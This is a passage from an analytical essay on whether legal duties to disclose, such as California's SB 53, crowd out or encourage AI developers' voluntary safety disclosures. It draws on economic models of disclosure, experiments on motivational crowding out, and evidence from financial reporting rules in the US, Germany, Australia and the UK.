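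Readers are as well informed as before the law if the cost falls to about 7.9. A larger fall can leave them better informed even though the law crowds out some voluntary disclosure. At a cost of 7, for example, only 72 percent of companies volunteer, fewer than before the law, but the remaining variance is also lower, at 4.6.

### Models that treat both kinds of disclosure together

The worked example assumes that the required and the voluntary information both concern a single number for quality. *Financial Reporting and Supplemental Voluntary Disclosures* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2007) describes substitution as the standard result when a manager's private information is a signal of the company's value. Several models change this assumption.

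Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, models how a company's willingness to volunteer information depends on the features of its required reports. In this model, mandatory and voluntary disclosure can be complements, but only if the information in the two is correlated in particular ways. One application is the choice between aggregated and disaggregated disclosure. An AI developer faces a similar choice between publishing one overall statement about risk and publishing separate results for biological, cyber and other dangers.

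Bagnoli and Watts assume that the private information helps readers interpret the required report. What a company volunteers then depends on whether the report contains good or bad news. To vary the example, suppose a required test result would move readers' valuation by up to 100 points, and the company privately knows what fraction of the result carries over to real use, with every fraction equally likely. Disclosing the fraction costs the equivalent of 10 points. After a good result, the company volunteers the fraction if it is above 20 percent, to get more credit. After a bad result, it volunteers the fraction if it is below 80 percent, to limit the damage. If the required result could move the valuation by only 10 points, disclosing the fraction would never be worth the cost.

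A mandate can therefore prompt voluntary explanation, but only if the results it produces are surprising. However, an abstract of a working-paper version of *Financial Reporting and Supplemental Voluntary Disclosures* reports that changes in mandatory rules can make voluntary disclosure less likely, even when readers use it to interpret the required reports.

Bertomeu, Vaysman and Xue (2021), in *Voluntary versus mandatory disclosure*, find that the most efficient mandate forces companies to disclose bad news below one threshold and leaves them to volunteer good news above a higher one. In the worked example, a law could require every company below 20 to disclose. Companies between 20 and 40 would then stay silent. Voluntary disclosure would fall to 60 percent, but mandatory disclosure would add 20 percent, so the total would remain at 80 percent. Readers would be just as uncertain on average,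 but no longer about the worst companies. If most companies were of middling quality, more of them would fall in the silent range, and fewer would have to pay for disclosure.

Bertomeu and colleagues call the voluntary disclosures that such a law replaces "excessive" because they treat the cost of disclosure as waste. Smith notes that disclosure may benefit others if the cost comes from giving away valuable information. A developer that publishes a good method for testing models may lose an advantage over its rivals, but the rivals' models may become safer. An efficient safety law would therefore preserve more voluntary disclosure than Bertomeu and colleagues' model implies.

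Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, add investors who do their own research and trade on it. Even when a company stays silent, its share price then partly reflects what these investors have found out. Better public information affects the company's decision in three ways:

- Readers are less uncertain, so they draw a less negative conclusion from silence. This discourages disclosure, as in the worked example.
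- Investors rely less on their own research, so the price of a silent company follows its true value less closely. A good company that stays silent gets less credit, which encourages disclosure.
- After a company stays silent, its share price can differ from its expected value because the risks of buying and selling are lopsided. Better public information shrinks the gap. This discourages disclosure if silent companies were underpriced and encourages it if they were overpriced.

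Companies that stay silent because disclosure is costly are underpriced, since investors know that their news falls below the threshold for disclosure. A silent company can be overpriced when it may lack the information and could turn out to be excellent. Banerjee and colleagues find that public information can increase voluntary disclosure in both cases. This requires a high disclosure cost and investors with precise private information when silence is due to cost, and a sufficiently precise public signal when companies may lack the information.

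A 2021 draft by Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith also shows the danger of a weak mandate. In its numerical examples, better public information left investors more uncertain overall when disclosure cost little and the public signal was imprecise. In the draft, this danger arises when managers very probably have the information and would publish it without a law. That agrees with the worked example, although the two models describe uncertainty differently.

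### Do the assumptions fit safety information?

In all these models, a company wants its audience to form the highest possible estimate of one quantity. But a frontier developer has several audiences, and they may disagree about what counts as good news. If a new AI model does very well on a test of cyberattack skills, investors may see a valuable product while a regulator sees a hazard. Staff may want evidence that the company takes the hazard seriously, and competitors may learn what is technically possible.

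Smith describes a 1990 model in which a company's disclosures reach both investors and an outside party that can harm the company and is more likely to do so after better news. Companies in that model may disclose only moderate results, hiding poor ones from investors and excellent ones from the outside party. If this model applies to AI, silence about a dangerous-capability test could follow either a weak result or an alarming one, so readers could not simply assume the worst. A mandate to publish such results would then supply information that market pressure does not.

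The models also assume that readers notice when a company doesn't disclose something. Investors expect an earnings forecast and ask why it is missing, but members of the public may never have heard of a test for deceptive behavior. Li, Peitz and Zhao study a company whose product contains a possibly harmful ingredient that some consumers don't know about. The company is more likely to disclose if more consumers are aware of the risk from the start. If a law required every large developer to discuss catastrophic risk, readers could learn what to look for, and companies would find it harder to leave the subject out. Required and voluntary disclosure would then be complements, though Li and colleagues do not model such a law.

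Milgrom also analyzed a buyer who can absorb only a few of the facts the salesman holds, and found that the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A long system card can have the same problem, because a reader who gets through only the summary sees what the company chose to put there. A law that specifies the summary's contents can bring unfavorable results to the reader's attention without lengthening the document.

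The assumption least likely to hold for safety claims is that outsiders can verify them. Grossman's argument covers statements that an outsider can check for free, such as the number of apples in a box. It excludes claims such as a doctor's boast of being the best in the world, because nobody can say exactly what would make it false. "Our safeguards are robust" is vague in much the same way, while a score on a public test with a published method is easier to check. If a company with excellent safeguards cannot prove that they are excellent, it has little hope of distinguishing itself from one that merely claims to have them, so unraveling never begins.

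Written records and penalties for false statements reduce this problem. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defended the assumption that managers can make verifiable announcements on the grounds that they learn about their firms from reading and drafting budgets. Much of what a developer knows about a model is likewise in test logs that an auditor could inspect. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that unraveling depends on antifraud laws strong enough to keep sellers truthful. The theory can also survive some exaggeration. Einhorn and Ziv (2010), in *Biased Voluntary Disclosure*, study managers who can distort what they volunteer, and the 2021 draft by Banerjee and colleagues cites later work by the same pair as showing that costly distortion leaves the basic analysis intact. But developers can distort vague claims with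 little risk of penalty, because a court would struggle to find them false. Mandatory audits could also make voluntary claims more believable, an idea that accounting researchers call the confirmation hypothesis.

The mechanism involving informed traders is harder to apply to AI developers. It requires a share price that reflects investors' private research, which a company without traded shares doesn't have. Investors in a listed company may also research its revenue more than the risk of a catastrophe. Independent evaluators and journalists could play a similar role if their findings affected a silent company's reputation. If they did less research because a law had produced official summaries, a careful but silent company would get less credit and might publish more. The public would also lose whatever the evaluators and journalists would have found.

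Companies also conceal bad news less consistently than the models predict. Smith reports that standard models cannot explain how often managers volunteer bad earnings forecasts. Managers may do so to build a reputation for candor, to avoid lawsuits, or for other reasons besides the current share price. Similarly, OpenAI included a section on deception in its GPT-5 system card, which is hard to explain if it only wanted to look as good as possible on the day of release.

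The costly-disclosure model seems most relevant to the detailed results behind a required risk summary, because readers can presume that a company with a summary has the results. The model predicts that some companies would stop publishing these details. In the worked example, companies between 50 and 70 stop disclosing, while those above 70 continue because they still gain by distinguishing themselves from adequate companies. Developers that had published details mainly to show that they were not among the worst should therefore cut back first. Where outsiders could not tell whether a company had run any tests, requiring it to state which assessments it performed should instead lead companies to disclose more results voluntarily.

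## Does a legal duty weaken a company's own reasons to volunteer?

Economic models of disclosure mostly assume that a company publishes when doing so raises its value. But people also do useful things because they believe in them or want others' respect, and a reward or penalty can weaken those motives. Economists call this motivational crowding out. If it affects AI developers, a disclosure law could reduce what they volunteer even if the costs and benefits of publishing stayed the same.

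### From blood donors to late parents

In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood by encouraging a "market mentality". The argument persuaded few economists. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes explain in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012) that there was little hard evidence at the time that altruism and similar motives had much influence on behavior, and even less that payment undermined them.

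The economist Bruno Frey later found some evidence that penalties can undermine people's own reasons for paying tax. In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), Bénabou and Tirole cited this work along with Frey and Reto Jegen's explanation that people who care about an activity lose the chance to show it once someone else rewards them for it or orders them to do it. A disclosure law is an order of this kind.

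The best-known experiment tested a fine for parents who picked up their children late from day care. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After counting late arrivals for four weeks, the researchers introduced a fine at six randomly selected centers. Parents who came at least ten minutes late owed 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The centers dropped the fine after week 16.

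| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contracts did not mention lateness, so those who came late too often risked an unknown and possibly serious consequence. Once the centers announced a small fine, parents had reason to believe nothing worse would happen. The paper's title suggests another explanation, that the fine turned a favor from the teachers into a priced service that parents could buy without guilt.

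Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment with ten centers in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005). Late arrivals rose again, and they rose further after the fine ended. But the effect is not universal. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to stop lateness. In an online survey by other researchers, people given a similar scenario said a fine would make them more punctual, though a survey is weaker evidence than real behavior.

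The explanation based on information could apply even to a company with no sense of guilt. Before SB 53, a developer that published little about safety risked unspecified consequences, such as a public outcry or a harsh new law. It now knows that the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. But the day-care fine applied to lateness itself, while SB 53 penalizes companies only for failing to meet its requirements. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about companies that already publish more than the law demands.

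### How a reward changes the meaning of a good deed

Bénabou and Tirole explain crowding out through reputation. In their model, people differ in how much they care about a cause and how much they care about money, and nobody else can observe either. A person chooses a contribution a to maximize, in simplified notation:

(v + my)a − C(a) + R

Here v is how much the person cares about the cause, m is how much they care about money, y is the reward per unit contributed, and C(a) is what the person gives up by contributing. R is the value of the reputation the contribution earns, which is higher if others conclude that the person is public-spirited and not greedy.

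A larger reward makes contributing more attractive, but it also makes the contribution harder to interpret, because observers cannot tell whether the person gave out of concern for the cause or for the money. Each contribution therefore does less for the person's reputation. If this loss outweighs the reward, people contribute less than they would without payment. *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (Ariely, Bracha and Meier) tested this idea experimentally and found that payment is more likely to backfire when others can see the good deed, as they can when a company publishes a safety report.

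### When crowding out appears in experiments

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments on how incentives interact with motives such as altruism and fairness. Crowding out was common, but in just under a third of the experiments, incentives strengthened people's own motives. Crowding out tended to occur when an incentive suggested that the person imposing it was selfish or distrustful, made the situation seem commercial, or threatened people's sense of autonomy. Incentives could strengthen motives when they supported a norm that people already shared. In one experiment, a small fine for overusing a common resource reinforced the restraint that Colombian villagers already showed.

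More recent work is less pessimistic than the early studies. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, incentives often succeed, but they can draw effort away from other worthwhile activities. This could happen at an AI developer without any change in motivation, if the specialists who used to write voluntary reports had to spend their time on required filings.

The experiments closest to a disclosure law set a minimum contribution and observe how people who already gave more respond. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) put students in Beijing into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. Every token contributed to the group paid each member 0.6 tokens, so contributing one cost the giver 0.4 tokens and earned the other three members 1.8 in total. Each student chose how much to contribute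 once without a minimum and once with a minimum of either two or seven tokens.

| Average contribution | No minimum | With the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum of two tokens** | | |
| Students who gave more than two without it | 10.76 | 9.10 |
| Students who gave two or less without it | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| All students | 7.58 | 7.69 |
| **Minimum of seven tokens** | | |
| Students who gave more than seven without it | 12.40 | 12.00 |
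| Students who gave seven or less without it | 2.90 | 9.40 |
| All students | 8.44 | 10.92 |

The low minimum reduced giving by 15 percent among students who already exceeded it, which canceled out almost all of the increase from the others. The high minimum had no significant effect on students already above it, and total contributions rose. Kocher and colleagues suggest that people may treat the minimum as a reference point, so a low one leads generous people to give less. If the same is true of companies, the few basic items that SB 53 requires of smaller frontier developers could do more harm than a demanding list would.

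Part of the 15 percent fall may be unrelated to the minimum, because people who give unusually large amounts on one occasion tend to give less on another. The seven-token minimum also ruled out very small contributions, which limited how far the average could fall. The difference between the two minimums is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

Lancker, Iyer and colleagues (2025), in *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?*, found a similar effect with rewards. They asked 2,058 people in rural Senegal to divide real money between themselves and a public cause, once with a private reward for donating and once without. The reward stopped increasing once donations reached a set amount. Among people who gave more than that amount without the reward, donations fell by 13 percent when it was available. The fall was largest among the most generous donors, and larger when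 people had first donated without a reward. Frontier developers resemble the people who first donated without a reward, because they published safety documents voluntarily for years before the laws existed.

Other evidence suggests that a general law would do less damage than a personal demand. In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, people became less generous toward a partner who had prevented them from choosing the most selfish options. But *Hidden Costs of Control*, which repeated the experiment three times with 364 people, found mostly small effects. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* found less harm when a rule applied to everyone in advance than when one person restricted another directly. A required minimum can even encourage generosity, since *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* found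 that people treated required contributions as a norm.

In all these experiments, individuals made quick decisions about small sums. A company decides through managers, lawyers and boards, and it may have several reasons to publish the same document. Whether crowding out also occurs in companies depends on which of those reasons a mandate affects.

### Convictions and reputation

Founders and staff may want to publish because they believe outsiders should be able to check a powerful technology for dangers. A mandate should not change that belief much. An engineer who thought in 2025 that the results of deception tests should be public has no obvious reason to change their mind because California now requires a summary of something else. A law could even strengthen the belief by confirming that society values the work.

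A legal duty could still make the conviction less influential inside the company. Before a law takes effect, colleagues who disagree about a report have to argue about how much the public ought to know. Afterward, anyone who wants a shorter report can answer that the company already complies. This would resemble the reference-point effect in the Beijing experiment, but it would arise from internal bargaining and could occur even if nobody's values changed.

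A mandate should raise the standard a company must meet to earn a reputation for caring about safety. Suppose 30 of 100 developers care strongly about safety, and before the law only those 30 publish a risk assessment. Readers can then conclude that any developer who publishes one cares. Once the law requires an assessment from everyone, readers can infer only a 30 percent chance that a given publisher cares. The 30 developers can restore the distinction by publishing something the law does not require, such as full test methods, provided that the other 70 find this too burdensome to copy. Models of disclosure costs also predict that some companies will keep distinguishing themselves, but in those models readers learn from a document's contents rather than from the decision to publish it.

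This works only if readers know which parts of a document are voluntary. If journalists and customers assume that the law requires everything in a system card, a company gets no credit for the extra pages. The pressure to publish more than the law requires also depends on how many companies already do. Bénabou and Tirole show that when most people contribute, the rest mainly want to avoid shame, and each contribution increases the pressure on them. When few contribute, the main attraction is standing out, and that fades as others join. If only a few developers published more than required, they would therefore gain prestige but put little pressure on the others until the practice became common.

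### Forestalling regulation

A company may also publish voluntarily, hoping that lawmakers will then see no need for a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this strategy for pollution. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then decides whether to campaign for stricter rules, which takes time and money. Suppose a law would bring the public benefits worth 10 but campaigning for it would cost 4. Companies can head off the campaign by voluntarily providing benefits worth just over 6, which is cheaper for them than complying with the law.

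Volunteering to head off regulation is hard to sustain when companies act separately, because each would prefer that its rivals make the effort. It also works only if modest efforts satisfy the people who might otherwise push for regulation. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

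Once a law passes, this reason for publishing disappears, because campaigners have already done the work of organizing and won. Any voluntary disclosure that companies kept up only to avert the law should then stop, unless stricter rules may follow. AI developers do face that prospect, since Governor Newsom proposed stricter rules in November 2026 and New York's new office can consider adding reporting requirements without a new statute. A developer might therefore keep publishing detailed test results to persuade officials that a requirement is unnecessary.

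A disclosure law can itself increase the threat of further regulation. In a 1998 draft, Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases in the United States fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation limited those releases. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to such groups. A federal law had required companies to report their releases since 1987. The researchers argue that the published figures made campaigning easier and so gave companies more reason to clean up, though there were no earlier data with which to measure the effect. If reports under SB 53 likewise helped campaigners identify dangerous practices, companies would have more reason to improve those practices. They would not necessarily have more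 reason to publish, since further disclosures could help the campaigners.

The history of SB 53 may also discourage developers from using this strategy again, since lawmakers turned the companies' voluntary frameworks into a legal requirement. Voluntary disclosure did not prevent a law, though it may have secured a milder one.

Companies sometimes restrain themselves for reasons other than the threat of a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* notes that companies often join voluntary agreements where that threat is weak. Innes and Sam (2008) list other possible motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, including avoiding boycotts and facing fewer inspections. The hope of gentler treatment from a regulator may even be stronger once the regulator has a law to enforce.

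### Keeping pace with competitors

Competition can encourage or discourage disclosure. If business customers come to expect detailed safety reports, a developer must match its rivals or risk losing sales. But publishing takes staff time and can reveal useful methods, so a developer may fall behind if it publishes and its rivals don't.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before the bill became law. It argued that without the bill, competition could put increasing pressure on developers to "dial back" their safety work and disclosure as their models grew stronger. A common duty, it said, would let developers compete on other things while all remained transparent. The late and missing safety reports of 2025 are consistent with this concern, but they do not prove that competition was the cause.

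For example, suppose there are two developers, and each published risk assessment increases public trust in the industry, which is worth 2 to each developer. Publishing an assessment costs 3. If both publish, each ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. But either could do better by not publishing, because it would still get 2 from its rival's assessment. If neither publishes, both get zero. A law that penalizes a developer by more than 1 for not publishing makes publishing the better choice for each, so both end up with 1 instead of zero.

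If there were a second document, such as the full results of deception tests, with the same benefits and drawbacks but no legal requirement, neither developer would publish it, for the same reason that neither published the assessment before the law. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a mandate to protect required disclosures, but it isn't direct evidence about voluntary ones. A mandate could increase or reduce those. A developer that no longer fears being undercut on risk assessments might have more room to volunteer other information. But if competition remains intense, it might cut its voluntary disclosures, since those are the only ones it can still legally drop.

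Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It already published a safety framework and system cards, so complying with the bill would cost it less than it would cost rivals that did not. It also asked for later rules to require more detail about tests and safeguards. This fits its argument, because a common duty can protect the publication of detailed results from competitive pressure only if the law requires those results.

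## What happened to voluntary disclosure when financial reporting duties grew?

Financial reporting offers far more evidence on these theories than AI regulation does. Companies in many countries must publish accounts, and some add information that no law requires, such as a forecast of next year's profit. Lawmakers have expanded the requirements many times, so researchers can study how voluntary disclosure changed afterward. Companies volunteered less information after some expansions and more after others.

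### Earnings guidance and the 8-K

Companies listed in the United States report important events on Form 8-K, which they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) between their regular reports. In 2004 the SEC required companies to report more events, such as signing or ending a major contract. It also set a deadline of four business days for most items, as Cooley's *SEC Posts Form 8-K Final Rules* explains. The newly required items soon made up more than half of all 8-K filings.

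Earnings guidance, a manager's public forecast of profit, is voluntary. Noh, So and Weber found in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures* (2019) that managers tended to give less guidance where firms filed more 8-Ks, and that this relation became stronger after 2004. They conclude that managers treat the two as substitutes.

They explain this by a change in what the filings contained. Before the 2004 rule change, companies tended to file more 8-Ks when profits were falling, so the form mainly carried bad news. That link weakened afterward, as companies began using 8-Ks for a wider range of information. Suppose a company wins a large contract. Under the old rules, it might have raised its profit forecast to let investors know. Under the new rules, it has to file the contract within days, and investors can work out much of the effect on profit themselves, so a new forecast adds less.

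Guidance was also becoming less popular in these years. IR Impact's *A moving target* (2005) reports a survey of 527 investor-relations officers in which 71 percent of companies were willing to give guidance, down from 77 percent in 2003. Critics such as the investor Warren Buffett said that guidance made managers fixate on the next quarter. Coca-Cola, where Buffett sat on the board, decided in 2002 to stop issuing it, two years before the new 8-K rules. But a general decline should have reduced guidance whether companies filed many 8-Ks or few, so it doesn't easily explain why the relation between 8-K filings and guidance became stronger.

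Poor performance is a more serious rival explanation. A company in trouble has more events to report and may be less willing to make forecasts, which would produce a negative relation between 8-Ks and guidance even if managers never saw one as a substitute for the other. If trouble were driving the result, however, the relation should have weakened after 2004, when 8-Ks became less closely tied to falling profits, but it strengthened. Still, the SEC changed the rules for listed companies generally, so there was no obvious group of similar, unaffected companies to compare them with.

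Investors may not have lost much from this substitution, because a signed contract is a fact and could inform them better than a forecast, which is a manager's opinion. Counting forms can also mislead, because Form 8-K has a separate item for voluntary disclosures, which are exempt from the four-day deadline. A company that files more 8-Ks may therefore be disclosing more voluntarily.

If required and voluntary information are substitutes, companies should also volunteer more when other information about them becomes scarcer. Hail, Wang and Zhang cite several studies that found this after events that made companies harder for investors to assess. But they also cite exceptions. Many companies stopped or changed their forecasts after the 2009 financial crisis and in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, apparently because managers themselves no longer knew what to expect.

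### German companies that stayed silent when others had to talk

Spillover might arise when a flour supplier is deciding whether to sell on credit to two bakeries in the same town. If one bakery publishes its accounts, the supplier learns about local demand and costs, and therefore something about the other bakery. A law that forces the first bakery to publish its accounts lets the second avoid publishing its own. The economists Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer formalized this argument in 2000. Other theories predict the opposite, because the second bakery might publish more to win back attention from the first.

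In *When you talk, I remain silent*, Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021) tested the idea on private companies in Germany. German law requires companies to publish financial statements if their owners have limited liability, because creditors cannot pursue those owners personally if the company fails. Companies whose owners have unlimited liability are exempt.

Germany had required companies to publish their financial statements since the 1980s, but for two decades only 5 to 10 percent complied. Fines were negligible, and local courts had no mandate to look for offenders. In 2007 Germany introduced central enforcement, escalating fines and a free online register. Compliance rose above 90 percent, and the statements of more than 900,000 companies became public for the first time.

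Breuer and colleagues obtained confidential data for 2000 to 2011 from Creditreform, Germany's largest corporate credit bureau, which sells assessments of whether companies are likely to pay their bills. The data cover several million companies. Creditreform gathers financial statements from public registers and directly from companies, so it held many statements even before the reform. The researchers compared how often it had a company's full statements before and after enforcement began. These are their estimates after adjusting for company size:

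| | Share with statements on file before | Change after the reform | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability (covered by the law) | 41.4% | +28.2 points | +68% |
| Unlimited liability (exempt) | 31.3% | −13.6 points | −43% |

Exempt companies made up 56 percent of the database. If these estimates held for every company in it, the reform would have raised the overall share with statements on file by about 5 percentage points. Without the fall among exempt companies, the gain would have been about 12 points. Crowding out would have canceled roughly three-fifths of the benefit, at least for users of this database.

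The timing supports a causal link. The two groups followed similar trends before the reform. Companies publish their accounts about a year late, so the 2006 statements became public only in late 2007. The share of exempt companies with statements on file barely changed for 2006 and then fell. The decline followed a different pattern from Germany's short recession in 2009, and it was larger in local industries where more companies had to publish, as expected from the argument about the two bakeries.

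These data show what a credit bureau collected, which isn't quite the same as what companies were willing to disclose. Creditreform fills in missing figures for assets, sales and staff using data from other companies in the same industry, so it may have stopped asking exempt companies for their accounts once it could estimate their finances this way. Those companies would then have disclosed less without having decided to.

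### Small companies next to medium-sized ones

To study companies' own decisions, Breuer and colleagues used a second boundary in the same law. A limited-liability company counted as small if it stayed below at least two of three thresholds for two years in a row: €4.84 million in assets, €9.68 million in sales and 50 employees. A small company had to publish only a condensed, unaudited balance sheet with short notes, while a medium-sized company had to publish an audited and more detailed balance sheet, an income statement, longer notes and a management report. Two companies of nearly the same size could therefore have very different duties.

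The researchers measured disclosure by the number of characters in each filing on the official register between 2008 and 2011. They then had to estimate how much each company would have published if nobody near the threshold had been under the heavier duty. For this they used much larger companies, with assets of about €66 million, on the assumption that such companies have strong reasons of their own to disclose and learn little from the filings of smaller neighbors. These companies published about 19,000 characters each, and readers clicked on their filings about 52 times, which comes to about 365 characters per click. A smaller company whose filing received 22 clicks should then publish:

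365 × 22 = 8,030 characters

Medium-sized companies at the threshold published about 8,440 characters (65 percent) more than this method predicts. Small companies there published about 3,580 characters (35 percent) fewer than predicted, a difference of a little over a page. By these figures, total disclosure near the threshold would fall if small companies outnumbered medium-sized ones by more than about 2.4 to 1. But most companies with assets below about €1.2 million published more than predicted, because even the light duty required more than they would have chosen to disclose.

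In both German comparisons, a 10 percent increase in disclosure by the more heavily regulated companies was associated with a fall of about 5 or 6 percent in disclosure by the other companies. The agreement is reassuring because the comparisons use different data and have different weaknesses.

The weak point of the second comparison is its benchmark, which assumes that a company with €4 million in assets would publish as much per interested reader as one with €66 million. Breuer and colleagues offer some support for this. Before 2007, when publishing was close to voluntary, smaller companies were, if anything, slightly more likely than larger ones to publish relative to the interest in their filings. The researchers also compared the gap between small and medium-sized companies across local markets, which cancels out the benchmark. The gap was wider where there were more medium-sized companies,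 where those companies had been pushed further beyond what they would have published by choice, and in industries whose companies tend to grow and shrink together.

Disclosure of sales also fell, which matters because a character count cannot distinguish useful figures from padding. Small companies did not have to reveal their sales, but 42 percent of those near the asset threshold did. Relative to medium-sized companies, they were less likely to reveal sales where there were more medium-sized companies nearby, and they published their accounts later.

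Secretive companies might also have kept themselves small to avoid the heavier duty. Breuer and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The shortfall began at around €1 million in assets, far below the threshold, but earlier research had found that companies hold down their size mainly when they are just below it. The effect was also strongest in crowded local markets, where earlier research suggests that companies have the least to gain from hiding their profits.

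As a check, the researchers looked at two other size boundaries. They found no spillover at the boundary between very small and small companies, where the law bound both groups. They also generally found none at the boundary between medium-sized and large companies, where most published more than the law required anyway. But medium-sized companies did cut back in places where the law had pushed large companies to publish more than they would have by choice. A mandate that only requires what companies already publish should therefore have little effect on companies outside it.

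### Audits and voluntary forecasts

According to the confirmation hypothesis, required reports can encourage voluntary disclosure because they let investors check it later. Suppose a manager forecasts a profit of $100 million, which investors cannot verify at the time. If the company later has to publish audited accounts showing a profit of $60 million, investors will see that the forecast was badly wrong and remember it the next time. A manager who expects this has a reason to forecast honestly, which gives investors a reason to believe the forecast. The later check matters even more in the United States, where a safe harbor rule protects many forecasts from lawsuits.

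Ray Ball, Sudarshan Jayaraman and Lakshmanan Shivakumar tested the hypothesis in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* (2012). They used American companies' audit fees as a measure of how thoroughly auditors had checked the accounts. Companies that committed to higher fees issued forecasts more often, and those forecasts were more specific, timely and accurate. Investors reacted more strongly to them.

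The main difficulty is that companies choose how much auditing to buy beyond the minimum. A company that values candor might pay for a thorough audit and also publish more forecasts, without one causing the other. High fees can also reflect a complicated business, which might give managers more to explain. The results fit the confirmation hypothesis, but they don't show what would happen if a law forced reluctant companies to accept stricter audits.

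Europe's switch to common accounting rules comes closer to that test because companies had no choice. From 2005 the European Union required listed companies to use International Financial Reporting Standards in their group accounts, and several other countries adopted the standards around the same time. In *Mandatory Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure* (2016), Xi Li and Holly Yang compared companies that had to switch with companies in countries that kept their own rules. They report that those that switched became more likely to issue profit forecasts and issued them more often.

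This is better evidence about mandates than the study of audit fees, because companies did not choose whether to adopt the new standards. But the standards also changed how companies measured profit, made accounts easier to compare across borders and attracted foreign investors, who may have asked for forecasts. Some European countries also tightened enforcement in the same years. Any of these changes could have caused the increase, so the increase doesn't prove that better confirmation was the reason.

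*Mandatory Disclosure, Voluntary Disclosure, and Stock Market Liquidity* (2013), by Jannis Bischof and Holger Daske, examines a mandate that covered a narrower subject. In 2010 and 2011, when investors worried that Greece and other countries might default, European supervisors tested whether about 90 banks could survive a severe downturn. They published the results along with each bank's holdings of government debt. Bischof and Daske found that the tested banks then voluntarily disclosed substantially more about these holdings than before.

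One explanation is that the published figures went out of date. A bank's holdings can change within weeks, and once investors had seen one set of figures, they could ask for newer ones. A bank that refused would have looked as if it had something to hide. The supervisors' release also gave every bank a common format. But the debt crisis was getting worse, which would have increased demand for such figures anyway. Comparing tested banks with untested ones only partly accounts for this, because supervisors selected mainly large banks, which investors watched most closely.

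Chen, Chi and Shevlin found in *A Tale of Two Forecasts* that voluntary disclosure can add information even when it concerns the same figure as a required one. American accounting rules make companies estimate their tax rate for the whole year when they prepare quarterly accounts, so the accounts in effect contain a forecast of it. Some managers also volunteer a forecast of the same rate when they discuss results with investors. They do so more often when the company's taxes are complicated, and their forecasts contain information that the required ones lack. This doesn't show that the requirement caused managers to volunteer more, only that a duty to report a number can leave room for a better voluntary estimate of it.

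### Companies that explained themselves or redacted details

A company may also volunteer information to control how readers interpret a required disclosure. In December 2015 the Australian Taxation Office began publishing each large company's total income, taxable income and tax owed. The figures could look damaging. A company with a billion dollars of income and no tax bill might be avoiding tax, or it might have thin profit margins or losses carried over from earlier years.

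Allison Kays found in *Voluntary Disclosure Responses to Mandated Disclosure* (2022) that companies responded to the published figures by volunteering more information about their taxes. Bagnoli and Watts's model predicts this response when a required report contains bad news that the company can put in context. The response was partly defensive, so readers could expect companies to choose explanations that suited them. Australia also introduced a voluntary code on tax transparency in 2016, which makes it harder to tell whether companies were reacting to the published figures or to official encouragement.

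Companies can also shift information in the other direction, from detailed filings to general statements. The SEC requires listed companies to file their most important contracts but lets them redact terms that would help competitors. Mirko Heinle, Delphine Samuels and Daniel Taylor found in *Disclosure Substitution* (2023) that companies that redacted these filings volunteered more information in summary form. For example, a company might redact the price it charges one customer and forecast its total sales instead. An investor valuing the company may find the total nearly as useful, but a competitor, or a researcher who needs the individual terms, would learn much less.

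This kind of exchange would dilute AI safety documents for their readers, because a longer general discussion of risk would not make up for missing test questions and scores. The SEC evidence also suggests that companies that redact aren't always secretive in general, since those that did also volunteered more information elsewhere.

### What British companies did when the duty ended

Most research looks at the effects of introducing a reporting duty, but the United Kingdom provides a test of removing one. From 2007 it required listed companies to publish statements between their half-yearly reports. These statements could be mostly descriptive and did not have to include a full set of quarterly accounts. The UK dropped the requirement in November 2014.

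Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017) that fewer than 10 percent of companies had stopped publishing quarterly statements by the end of 2015, after the duty to publish them ended. This suggests that most were not publishing only because they had to. Investors had come to expect the statements, and a company that dropped them risked looking as if its business had worsened. The duty had apparently created a habit that outlasted it, though one year is a short period to judge by, and some companies had published quarterly information before the duty began in 2007.

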